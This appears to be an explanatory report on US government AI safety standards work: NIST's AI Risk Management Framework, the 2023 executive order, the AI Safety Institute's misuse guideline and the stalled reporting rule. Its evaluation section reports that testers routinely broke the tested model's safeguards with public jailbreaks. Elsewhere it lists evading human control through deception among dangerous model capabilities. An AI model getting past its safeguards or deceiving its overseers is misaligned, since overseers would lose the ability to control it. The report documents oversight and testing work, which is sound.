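# Government AI safety standards processes in the United States and why they stall

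## How the United States makes technical standards

Since 2019, US government agencies have worked on standards for how developers should build, measure and test AI systems so that the systems do not cause serious harm. Most of this work has gone through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does measurement research and cannot regulate AI companies. NIST published a voluntary guide to AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023. After an executive order that October, it set up the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Another executive order, in June 2026, dealt with testing models before release, and that September six AI companies signed a nonbinding White House accord. Members of Congress have also introduced bills on these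 subjects. Much of this work stalled. Officials revoked some of it, kept some from the public and left much unfinished.

Since September 2026, federal agencies have had instructions to call AI "super intelligence." NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is therefore the agency's old AI topic page under a new title, and CAISI is now CAISSI.

### Standard, guideline, evaluation, regulation

Suppose the worry is that a language model could help a novice break into the control system of a water plant.

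An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give the model a hundred break-in tasks on a simulated plant and count the ones it completes. A second team that used easier tasks or allowed more attempts per task could get a very different number for the same model.

A standard is a documented, agreed way of doing, measuring or testing something. For the water plant, it would fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the software tools the model may use and the scoring, so that a score of forty out of a hundred means the same thing at different laboratories. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), defines standards broadly to include terminology, test methods and management practices. It excludes institutional codes of ethics,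 so an AI company's statement of principles would probably not count as a standard.

A guideline is advice that an agency such as NIST publishes, and it has no legal force of its own. It might recommend that developers run the water-plant test before each release and tighten the model's safeguards if the score is high.

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it. It might forbid the release of any model that completes more than ten of the hundred tasks, and set a fine.

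People often confuse guidelines, standards, evaluations, and regulation, partly because one office can handle several of them. CAISI's mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, covers security guidelines, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. It mentions regulation only once, in giving CAISI the job of guarding against foreign governments' regulation of American technology.

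### Who writes the standards

NIST describes the American standards system as bottom-up and industry-driven, with the federal government taking part as an equal partner. In some other countries, the government directs standards work itself.

Technical societies, trade associations and similar private bodies write most US technical standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, coordinates these bodies. It accredits their procedures, audits them, provides an appeals process and approves their standards as American National Standards (ANSI, 2024). ANSI does not write the standards that carry its name; the Laser Institute of America, for example, wrote ANSI Z136.1, on laser safety. By ANSI's count, more than 240 independent developers hold its accreditation. ANSI is also the sole US representative to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

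ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, set up a joint subcommittee on AI in October 2017. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal involvement in AI standards, listed the subcommittee's projects on terminology, bias, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. So private and international bodies were already working on AI standards when the federal government started.

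"Voluntary consensus standard" is a term of art for what these bodies produce when they follow open procedures. OMB asks for five things:

- Interested parties can take part, and can see how the process works.
- A broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates.
- Participants get notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicting views.
- Someone impartial hears appeals about procedure.
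- The result has general agreement, which need not mean unanimity.

Balance looks hardest to achieve for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because a handful of companies hold much of the technical knowledge.

NIST (2024) states that, despite its name, the agency is not a standards development organization. It distinguishes measurement standards, which are its own specialty, from documentary standards, which are written specifications for things like safety or interoperability. NIST usually works out how to measure something, and a private body then turns the method into a documentary standard. For example, NIST developed test methods and performance metrics for ground and aerial robots used in emergency response. Buyers used them to compare robots, and a committee of ASTM International, a private standards body, took up the methods for standardization.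 A water-plant test for language models could in principle become a standard in the same way.

### What the 1995 Act and Circular A-119 require

Congress wrote the preference for private standards into law with the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. Section 12(d) requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and help draft standards when that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may depart from the rule if following it would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to OMB.

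OMB's Circular A-119 instructs agencies on how to meet their duty to use private standards unless doing so is impractical. Its 2016 revision applies "use" to regulations, purchases and other mission-related activities. It defines "impractical" broadly, to include cases where the private standard would be ineffective or less useful than another. The duty is therefore strongly worded but fairly easy to avoid, as long as the agency explains its reasons in writing. These explanations have gone to OMB in a yearly report since 1997 (NIST, 2023).

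Both texts govern agencies and impose no duties on AI companies. A few of OMB's provisions are directly relevant to AI. If no suitable private standard exists, an agency may write its own or ask a private body to write one. If a private body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, the agency should join that work instead of writing its own. Agencies should also prefer performance standards, which specify the result but not the method. For the water plant, that means a limit on the model's score rather than a required training technique. Agencies keep whatever authority Congress gave them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

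OMB says the government should lead or convene standards work only in "exceptional circumstances", but NIST or the White House has led or convened most federal AI safety work.

The basic arrangement has outlasted several changes of administration. In April 2026 the Energy Department still kept templates for its annual submissions on the page *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026). ANSI published a new edition of the national standards strategy in January 2026, which reaffirms private-sector leadership, according to NIST's *United States Standards Strategy Released* (2026). The earlier draft, ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy (Draft)* (2025), gives government a "vital complementary role".

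### How NIST writes a document, and the start of federal AI work

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. The order gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal engagement in technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan was the first product of federal AI standards work, and NIST followed its usual steps in writing it.

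NIST began by publishing a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It asked the public which AI standards existed, which were missing and what agencies should do about the gaps. The notice drew 97 comments. NIST also held a workshop for more than 400 people, about half of whom attended by webcast, and consulted other agencies. In July it released a draft, and over 40 organizations commented on it, according to Inside Privacy (2019). NIST published the final version on August 9, a day before the deadline.

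NIST considers comments on its documents but decides the content itself. Commenters have no vote, and a company that dislikes the outcome has no appeals panel of the kind ANSI requires. The open process improves a document's chances of acceptance, since companies that contributed to it are more likely to use it. The process also takes time, and every step requires staff, money and superiors who are willing to publish.

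NIST's plan named nine areas for AI standards, including safety, risk management, performance testing and trustworthiness. Some standards were already available in every area except trustworthiness. NIST also judged that standardization of AI safety and risk management was still in its "formative stages" and needed research before anyone could write sound standards. The plan warned that a standard issued too early fixes an understanding of the technology that may be wrong, while one issued too late arrives after the dominant products have become the de facto standard. Nobody in 2019 could say which danger was closer for AI, so the recommendations were modest: a federal standards coordinator, more research and metrics, partnerships with industry, and engagement abroad. NIST later reported on the steps taken to carry them out, at the request of a congressional committee.

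The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years, and the AI RMF is the result. Congress passed the act as part of the annual defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021 over President Trump's veto. The 2019 instruction was an executive order, a president's written directive to federal agencies that the next president can revoke. The act is more durable because it stays in force until Congress repeals it.

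### How advice becomes binding

NIST cannot make its AI guidelines compulsory for private companies. Someone else has to act, and there are four ways in which that happens.

A legislature can write the document into a statute. The statute may require companies to follow the document, or it may offer a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it follows the document. Some state legislatures have cited the AI RMF in this way.

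A regulator can make a technical standard binding by naming it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The standard's contents then have the force of the rule. The agency needs authority from Congress over the subject, and normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments first. OMB asks agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner for urgent reasons of health, safety or technological change. Several generations of AI models can be released in that time, so a rule that incorporated a water-plant test could easily end up relying on tasks that every new model passes.

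A buyer can require a test in its contracts. If the Defense Department required every supplier of language models to submit a score on the water-plant test, companies that wanted the sale would run the test. This approach is quick and needs no new statute, but it reaches only companies that want to sell to the government, and the next contract can drop the requirement.

Finally, a court can treat the document as evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence case, the question is whether the defendant took the precautions that a reasonably careful person would have taken, and a published guideline helps to answer it. If an attacker used a model to shut down a water plant, the utility's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a test that NIST recommended. The guideline is usually only evidence and doesn't settle the case. A company that follows common industry practice may still lose,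 because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Courts consider the guideline in this way only after harm has occurred, and the parties don't learn how much weight it carries until the judgment.

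### Four ways to stall

A process stalls, in the sense that matters for the federal AI efforts, when it meets any of four ends.

- A president or agency head revokes it. Work that rests on an executive order alone is the most exposed, since undoing it takes one signature.
- Officials withhold its results. The evaluations go on, perhaps, but the public and other developers do not see them.
- The agency leaves it unfinished. A draft goes out for comment and no final version follows, often with no announcement that the work has stopped.
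- Congress never gives it a basis in law. The work may continue for years on voluntary agreements and presidential instructions, and every change of leadership puts it at risk.

One effort can stall in more than one of these ways. For example, a draft may never become final because the order behind it was revoked. It is debatable whether the lack of a statute is a failure. Someone who trusts the private system would say that safety standards belong with industry bodies and need no act of Congress. Private standards also have a practical advantage, since no president can revoke them. The federal AI documents have had no such protection, though the AI RMF began from a stronger position than most because an act of Congress supported it.

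## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2026

Unlike most later federal work on AI safety, the AI RMF went through every step NIST had planned and became a finished document. NIST took 18 months to get from the first public notice to version 1.0.

### How NIST wrote it

On July 29, 2021, NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register, asking for help with the AI risk framework that Congress had ordered. It first gave the public three weeks to respond, then extended the deadline to September 15. Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the agency's AI work, expected several drafts and thought version 1.0 could appear by the end of 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021).

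NIST held its first workshop on the framework from October 19 to 21, 2021, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In December it released a concept paper, took comments on it until January 25, 2022, and set early 2023 as its target for version 1.0. The first full draft came out in March 2022, with comments due by April 29, and a second draft followed in August. NIST also held two more workshops after the first draft, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

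NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after Congress's two-year deadline. By then NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, was one of the commenters. In *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), EPIC thought the guidance would improve practice at most businesses and credited NIST with covering more kinds of harm than before, including risks to racial equity. Material on such risks became a target in 2025.

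### The four functions in a hospital

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its consequences, and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

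The second part groups the working instructions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST splits these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result an organization should reach, such as having an inventory of its AI systems.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a triage model that uses vital signs and nurses' notes to rank patients arriving at the emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor.

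**Govern** covers the whole hospital and every model it uses. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The hospital decides who can approve a model, who monitors it and who can retire it, and it trains the staff involved. Because an outside vendor supplies the triage model, the hospital also needs a fallback in case the model fails, perhaps having nurses alone rank patients again.

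In **Map**, the hospital studies the model in the setting where it will be used. It writes down what the model is for, who will use it and what it cannot do. It might discover that the vendor trained the model almost entirely on adults, so nobody knows how well it ranks children. It works out what harm each kind of error would do. A patient with a heart attack who is ranked too low may die in the waiting room, while a patient with a sprained ankle who is ranked too high wastes a doctor's time. The hospital also decides how nurses will oversee the rankings and how much risk it will accept. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

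**Measure** covers testing, which NIST wants done under conditions similar to actual use, so the hospital might run the model on its own past patients' records. The hospital checks safety, security and privacy, and whether errors affect some groups of patients more than others. Independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, should take part. The hospital won't be able to measure some things, such as whether nurses will slowly stop questioning the rankings, and it should record those too.

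**Manage** means acting on the results. The hospital decides whether to proceed and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk. For example, it could avoid the risk to children by keeping them out of the system, and mitigate the risk of missed heart attacks by having a nurse review every patient with chest pain whom the model ranks low. Once the model is running, the hospital monitors it, keeps a way to switch it off and tells the people affected about incidents.

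NIST does not require users to follow this order or apply every category, and it states that the actions are not a checklist.

### No thresholds

Suppose the tests show that the model gives a low ranking to 3 of every 100 critically ill patients. Should the hospital buy it?

Under the measure function, the hospital should show that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, but the hospital chose that figure itself under the map function. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions, since one with a limit of 2 in 100 would reject the model and one with a limit of 5 in 100 would buy it.

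A sensible limit would presumably depend on how often nurses make the same mistake without the model. NIST recognizes that this comparison needs a human baseline, but says baselines are hard to set systematically because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

In the document's firmest passage, on unacceptable risk, NIST says that if severe harms are already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk. NIST gives no test for whether a risk is catastrophic, so the organization that wants to use or sell the system also decides this.

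NIST acknowledges that the framework may not yet be ready for use in settings where nobody can settle what level of risk is tolerable. Frontier models look like such a case, at least for their worst risks, because developers, governments and the public have no agreed figure for how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

### Is it too general?

An auditor could not easily fail anyone under this framework. The auditor could check that the hospital has a policy, a test report and a documented tolerance, but could not say that the tolerance was too lax, because NIST provides nothing to compare it with. A careless company with good paperwork might look much like a careful one. This matters in practice now that some state laws cite the framework, because someone has to decide what following it means.

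NIST had several reasons for not setting risk tolerances in the framework. It wanted the document to serve organizations of every size in every sector, and an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in an emergency department. Some sectors already have their own rules on acceptable risk, which NIST did not want to override. Tolerances also change as the technology and public expectations change.

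NIST wrote in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game metrics or use them for purposes they don't suit. A threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable. If the hospital's vendor could tune the model to the test, the model could meet a limit of 2 in 100 in testing and still exceed it in use.

These reasons seem good enough to justify leaving a single number out of a general document, but they are weaker reasons for leaving numbers out everywhere. NIST could have proposed limits for particular uses once tests for them had matured. It asked organizations only to determine and document their risk tolerances. It could also have asked them to publish those tolerances, which would have required no agreement on metrics and would have let outsiders compare one hospital with another.

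### The generative AI profile

NIST addresses the framework's generality with profiles, which are versions of the framework for one sector, technology or use. The most important so far covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates the profile's release to July 26, 2024, a year and a half after version 1.0. ChatGPT came out only two months before version 1.0, too late to shape the framework much.

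The profile added a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (confident false statements), easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, help for cyberattackers, and the mass production of misleading content. It also added roughly 200 suggested actions, which NIST matched to the framework's subcategories so that a user can look up what a general instruction means for a language model.

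If the hospital's triage model were a language model that also summarized the nurses' notes, a summary might include a symptom that no nurse had recorded. The profile includes this risk, which the 2023 text does not name, and suggests ways to test for it. The hospital would still have to decide how many invented symptoms to tolerate.

A second profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it on April 7, 2026. The profile would point operators to specific practices for managing risk.

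### The instruction to revise the framework

NIST planned to revise the framework after people had used it for several years, and promised a review with formal public input by 2028. Before that review, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Read literally, the instruction requires only small edits. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the four functions. The title of one category under govern includes diversity, equity and inclusion, and two subcategories call for demographic diversity among the people who assess risks. One subcategory under measure covers the environmental impact of training and managing models, which an editor might treat as a reference to climate change. The hospital's check for uneven errors falls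 under a separate subcategory on fairness and bias, which the instruction does not mention.

A broader reading of the instruction would affect more of NIST's guidance, because the generative AI profile covers false and misleading content at length. The instruction does not specify whether NIST should also edit the profile.

By late 2026 NIST had apparently not published a revised text. The trail is as follows:

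- In February 2026, industry groups wrote to the Commerce Department about the "targeted modifications" it was preparing.
- On March 27, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future products, in slides for its advisory committee.
- On August 21, a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource site still described the revision as in progress, with no date.
- In early December, a list of recent AI news from NIST included no revised framework. The list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence.

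The revision has been stalled for more than 16 months, though it could be a short list of deletions. The full 2023 text remains online, including the passages the White House wants removed, and organizations can still use it.

### Adoption and effect

In a February letter, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other industry associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure, according to *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They said the framework had become "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development", partly because it provides a common vocabulary, and that companies had "invested heavily" in putting it into practice.

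The letter is decent evidence of adoption, because trade associations do not usually lobby to save a document their members ignore. But the associations also have an interest in voluntary, flexible guidance, and those are the qualities they praised. The letter as reported includes no figures on how many companies use the framework or how much of it they apply.

In 2023 NIST put off the question of whether the framework makes AI systems safer, saying that it would later work with the AI community to develop ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness. In the meantime it encouraged users to check whether their risk management had improved. A good study would be hard to do. Careful organizations are probably more likely to adopt the framework, so a lower accident rate among adopters would not prove that the framework had caused it.

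### NIST's other AI documents

NIST has kept writing about AI outside CAISI, mostly on cybersecurity and testing. Few of the newer documents are final.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Terms for attacks on machine learning, and defenses | Final |
| IR 8621 | Report on a workshop about AI incidents | Final, November 2, 2026 |
| SP 2400-102, 2026 edition | Update of the attack terms, with a focus on AI agents | Draft; comments due December 18, 2026 |
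| IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft, December 16, 2025; comments under review in November 2026 |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | How to design an evaluation | Draft; comments closed October 6, 2026 |
| Quick-start guide | Using AI for cybersecurity analysis and reporting | Preliminary draft; comments closed October 15, 2026 |
| SP 800-53 control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Draft outline, January 2026 |

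The first two rows represent less progress than they appear to. NIST (2026) is already updating the attack terms to cover agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. The workshop report mostly sets out work still to do. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin lists updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as a priority. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and possibly another for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Ordinary incident plans do not deal well with failures that involve no attack, such as a triage model sending a dying patient to the back of the queue.

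The Cyber AI Profile is the most developed of the drafts. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that predates the AI RMF, to three tasks. A hospital, for example, would use it to protect its triage model from tampering, to spot intruders with AI, and to prepare for attackers who use AI. NIST also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each item, which gives users more direction than the AI RMF does. After the comment period, NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November, and a full public draft normally comes between a preliminary draft and any final version.

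TEVV-Athlon is a four-stage method for building an evaluation from a series of events, as in a decathlon. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes how each organization designs an assessment around its own aims. This suits a hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on its own wards. It is less useful for comparing results between two hospitals, because they may have run different events.

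Comparable results would need a standard, and NIST has a pilot project to produce some. NIST writes a "zero draft", a first text for a private standards body to take over. By March 2026 it had released outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, but not the full drafts. If a private body adopts one, the result could become a voluntary consensus standard.

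## The 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute's unfinished guidelines

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023, nine months after NIST published the AI RMF. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers workers, civil rights, privacy and much else. NIST's guidance remained voluntary, but the order's safety provisions would require the largest developers to report to the government, which the AI RMF had not done. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before much of this work was finished.

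### What the order required

NIST had 270 days to produce several documents, including the generative AI profile and a similar companion to its guide on secure software development. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in hacking and biology, and to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws in a system as an attacker would.

The red-teaming guidelines were mainly for "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.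 A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing such models. Its authority was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for the national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other dangers.

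In the water-plant example, a developer could probably have declined to run NIST's break-in test, since the order did not clearly require it. A developer above the reporting threshold that did run the test would have had to report the score to the government, but no score would have obliged the company to stop.

Biden's order required the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of the guidelines mandatory, through regulation or other means.

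### The computing threshold

The reporting duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

At full speed, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second would reach the threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 11.6 days. Large training runs do not reach full speed. At 40 percent of it, a plausible figure, the run would take 29 days.

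Computing power is an attractive trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. But it is a crude measure of danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) questioned computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The government's own guideline writers conceded in January 2025 that the relationship between computing power and misuse risk was uncertain. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models each year. To address this, the order required the Commerce Department to update the figures regularly. The threshold seems defensible for a duty that only involved reporting, because the developer of a harmless model that crossed it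 would only have to do some paperwork.

### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

The Commerce Department announced AISI two days after Biden signed the order. No statute established the institute. In February 2024 the department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help AISI with its research and guidelines.

AISI could not compel developers to hand over their models, so it negotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give AISI access to major new models before and after their public release. AISI planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

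### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and they tried to defeat its safeguards. They compared it with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task and a description of the available software tools. The model reasoned in writing and proposed a command, the testers' system ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, and the model received the output and proposed its next step. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results:

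| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

The gap in the first row is one challenge, 13 solved against 14. With only 40 challenges, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the US hacking test did not distinguish the new model from the best older model.

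AISI tested the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on every type of question except reading tables. When AISI gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and most of them worked. The UK institute also found it could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

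In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had limited time and spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so a determined user might have got more out of the model. They had not set a score that would count as too dangerous, and AISI had no power to delay a release. Anthropic received the initial findings before releasing the model, and the institutes published them four weeks after the release. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and published those results in December.

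### The guideline on misuse

AISI's main written work was NIST AI 800-1, a guideline on the risk that people will deliberately misuse dual-use foundation models. The order's 270-day deadline fell on July 26, 2024. NIST published final versions of three documents that day, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), but AI 800-1 came out only as a first draft.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has seven objectives and 20 practices, each with recommendations and a list of records to keep.

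1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the developer looks at what similar models can do and writes a threat profile. The profile might describe a novice who wants to cut off a town's water, the steps the attack would take and the steps a model could help with. The developer then estimates how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do.
2. **Plan.** The developer decides which safeguards each expected capability would need, and what to do if they prove inadequate.
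3. **Protect the model, if necessary.** A thief who copies the weights can avoid the developer's safeguards. The developer might therefore require two employees to approve any access to them.
4. **Measure.** The developer starts with cheap automated tests and moves to realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A red team then attacks the safeguards, knowing at least as much about them as a real attacker would. If the red team has less time or skill than the attacker, the developer can make its task easier to compensate.
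5. **Mitigate before release.** The developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and considers leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after the release. If the risk is still too high, it decides whether to change or delay the release.
6. **Monitor and respond.** The developer watches for misuse, protects employees who report problems, promises not to sue good-faith researchers and pays rewards for the flaws they find.
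7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

AI 800-1 is much more specific than the AI RMF about what a good test looks like. For example, an auditor could check whether a red team had been denied information that any attacker could find. But as in the AI RMF, developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

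### Open models and the second draft

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot then monitor how people use the model, block an abusive user or recall a dangerous version, and users can remove the model's refusals with further training. The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended releasing weights only once the developer was adequately managing the misuse risk. Many of the safeguards it suggested depend on control that these developers give up, so it would have been hard to follow the guideline and still publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

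The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, sent a detailed response in September 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. It also wanted AISI to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. Other commenters wanted additions. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for an incident-reporting mechanism and attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents.

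AISI heard from more than 70 experts and released the second draft on January 15, 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the changes, which include new appendices on testing, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, advice for companies that host or adapt other developers' models, and revisions to make the guideline proportionate for open models. For example, AISI suggested that a developer could first offer a model through its own servers, see how people use it, and publish the weights later.

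AISI also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. If free hacking tools and older models would get the novice halfway into the water plant, the developer should count only the additional help the new model gives. This matters to developers of open models because a new open model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release but works less well for a series. Ten models might each add a little to what the novice can do, and every developer could correctly report a small marginal risk while the total became large.

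Some of the firmer language disappeared between the drafts:

- In July, AISI asked developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile. In January, it asked them to consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances".
- The July draft listed canceling a release among the options when the risk was too high. The same passage in January mentioned only changing or delaying it.
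- In July, AISI wanted developers to share information with independent recipients who could publicly disclose failings in risk management. The January draft dropped this recommendation.

These changes probably made the guideline easier to accept but also made a company's failures harder to spot. AISI did keep its advice to halt development if the risk of theft became too high. The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. At least one safety group also liked the second draft. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised its "structured and pragmatic guidance".

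Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. The comment period still ran until March 15, 2025, as planned, and its close is the last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*. A later update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) described the guideline as an active initiative as of August 2025, but a company blog is weak evidence. NIST has apparently published neither a final version nor a withdrawal notice in the more than 20 months since comments closed.

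NIST could still have finished the guidelines after Trump revoked the executive order, because the second draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect.

### The reporting rule

The Commerce Department began collecting reports before it had a rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On September 11, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting regular.

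Under the proposal, a company that planned in April to start a large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's plans, security and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had to keep filing notices every quarter. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

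BIS kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below it. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so the public and other developers would not have seen them.

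The Defense Production Act is about the industrial base for national defense, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to connect safety reports to that purpose. BIS argued that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who would use such models. BIS made a similar case in a shorter statement.

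Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still described the rule as unfinished. BIS seems never to have issued a final version. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, the government could let it lapse without repealing anything once the executive order was revoked.

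### What the revocation ended

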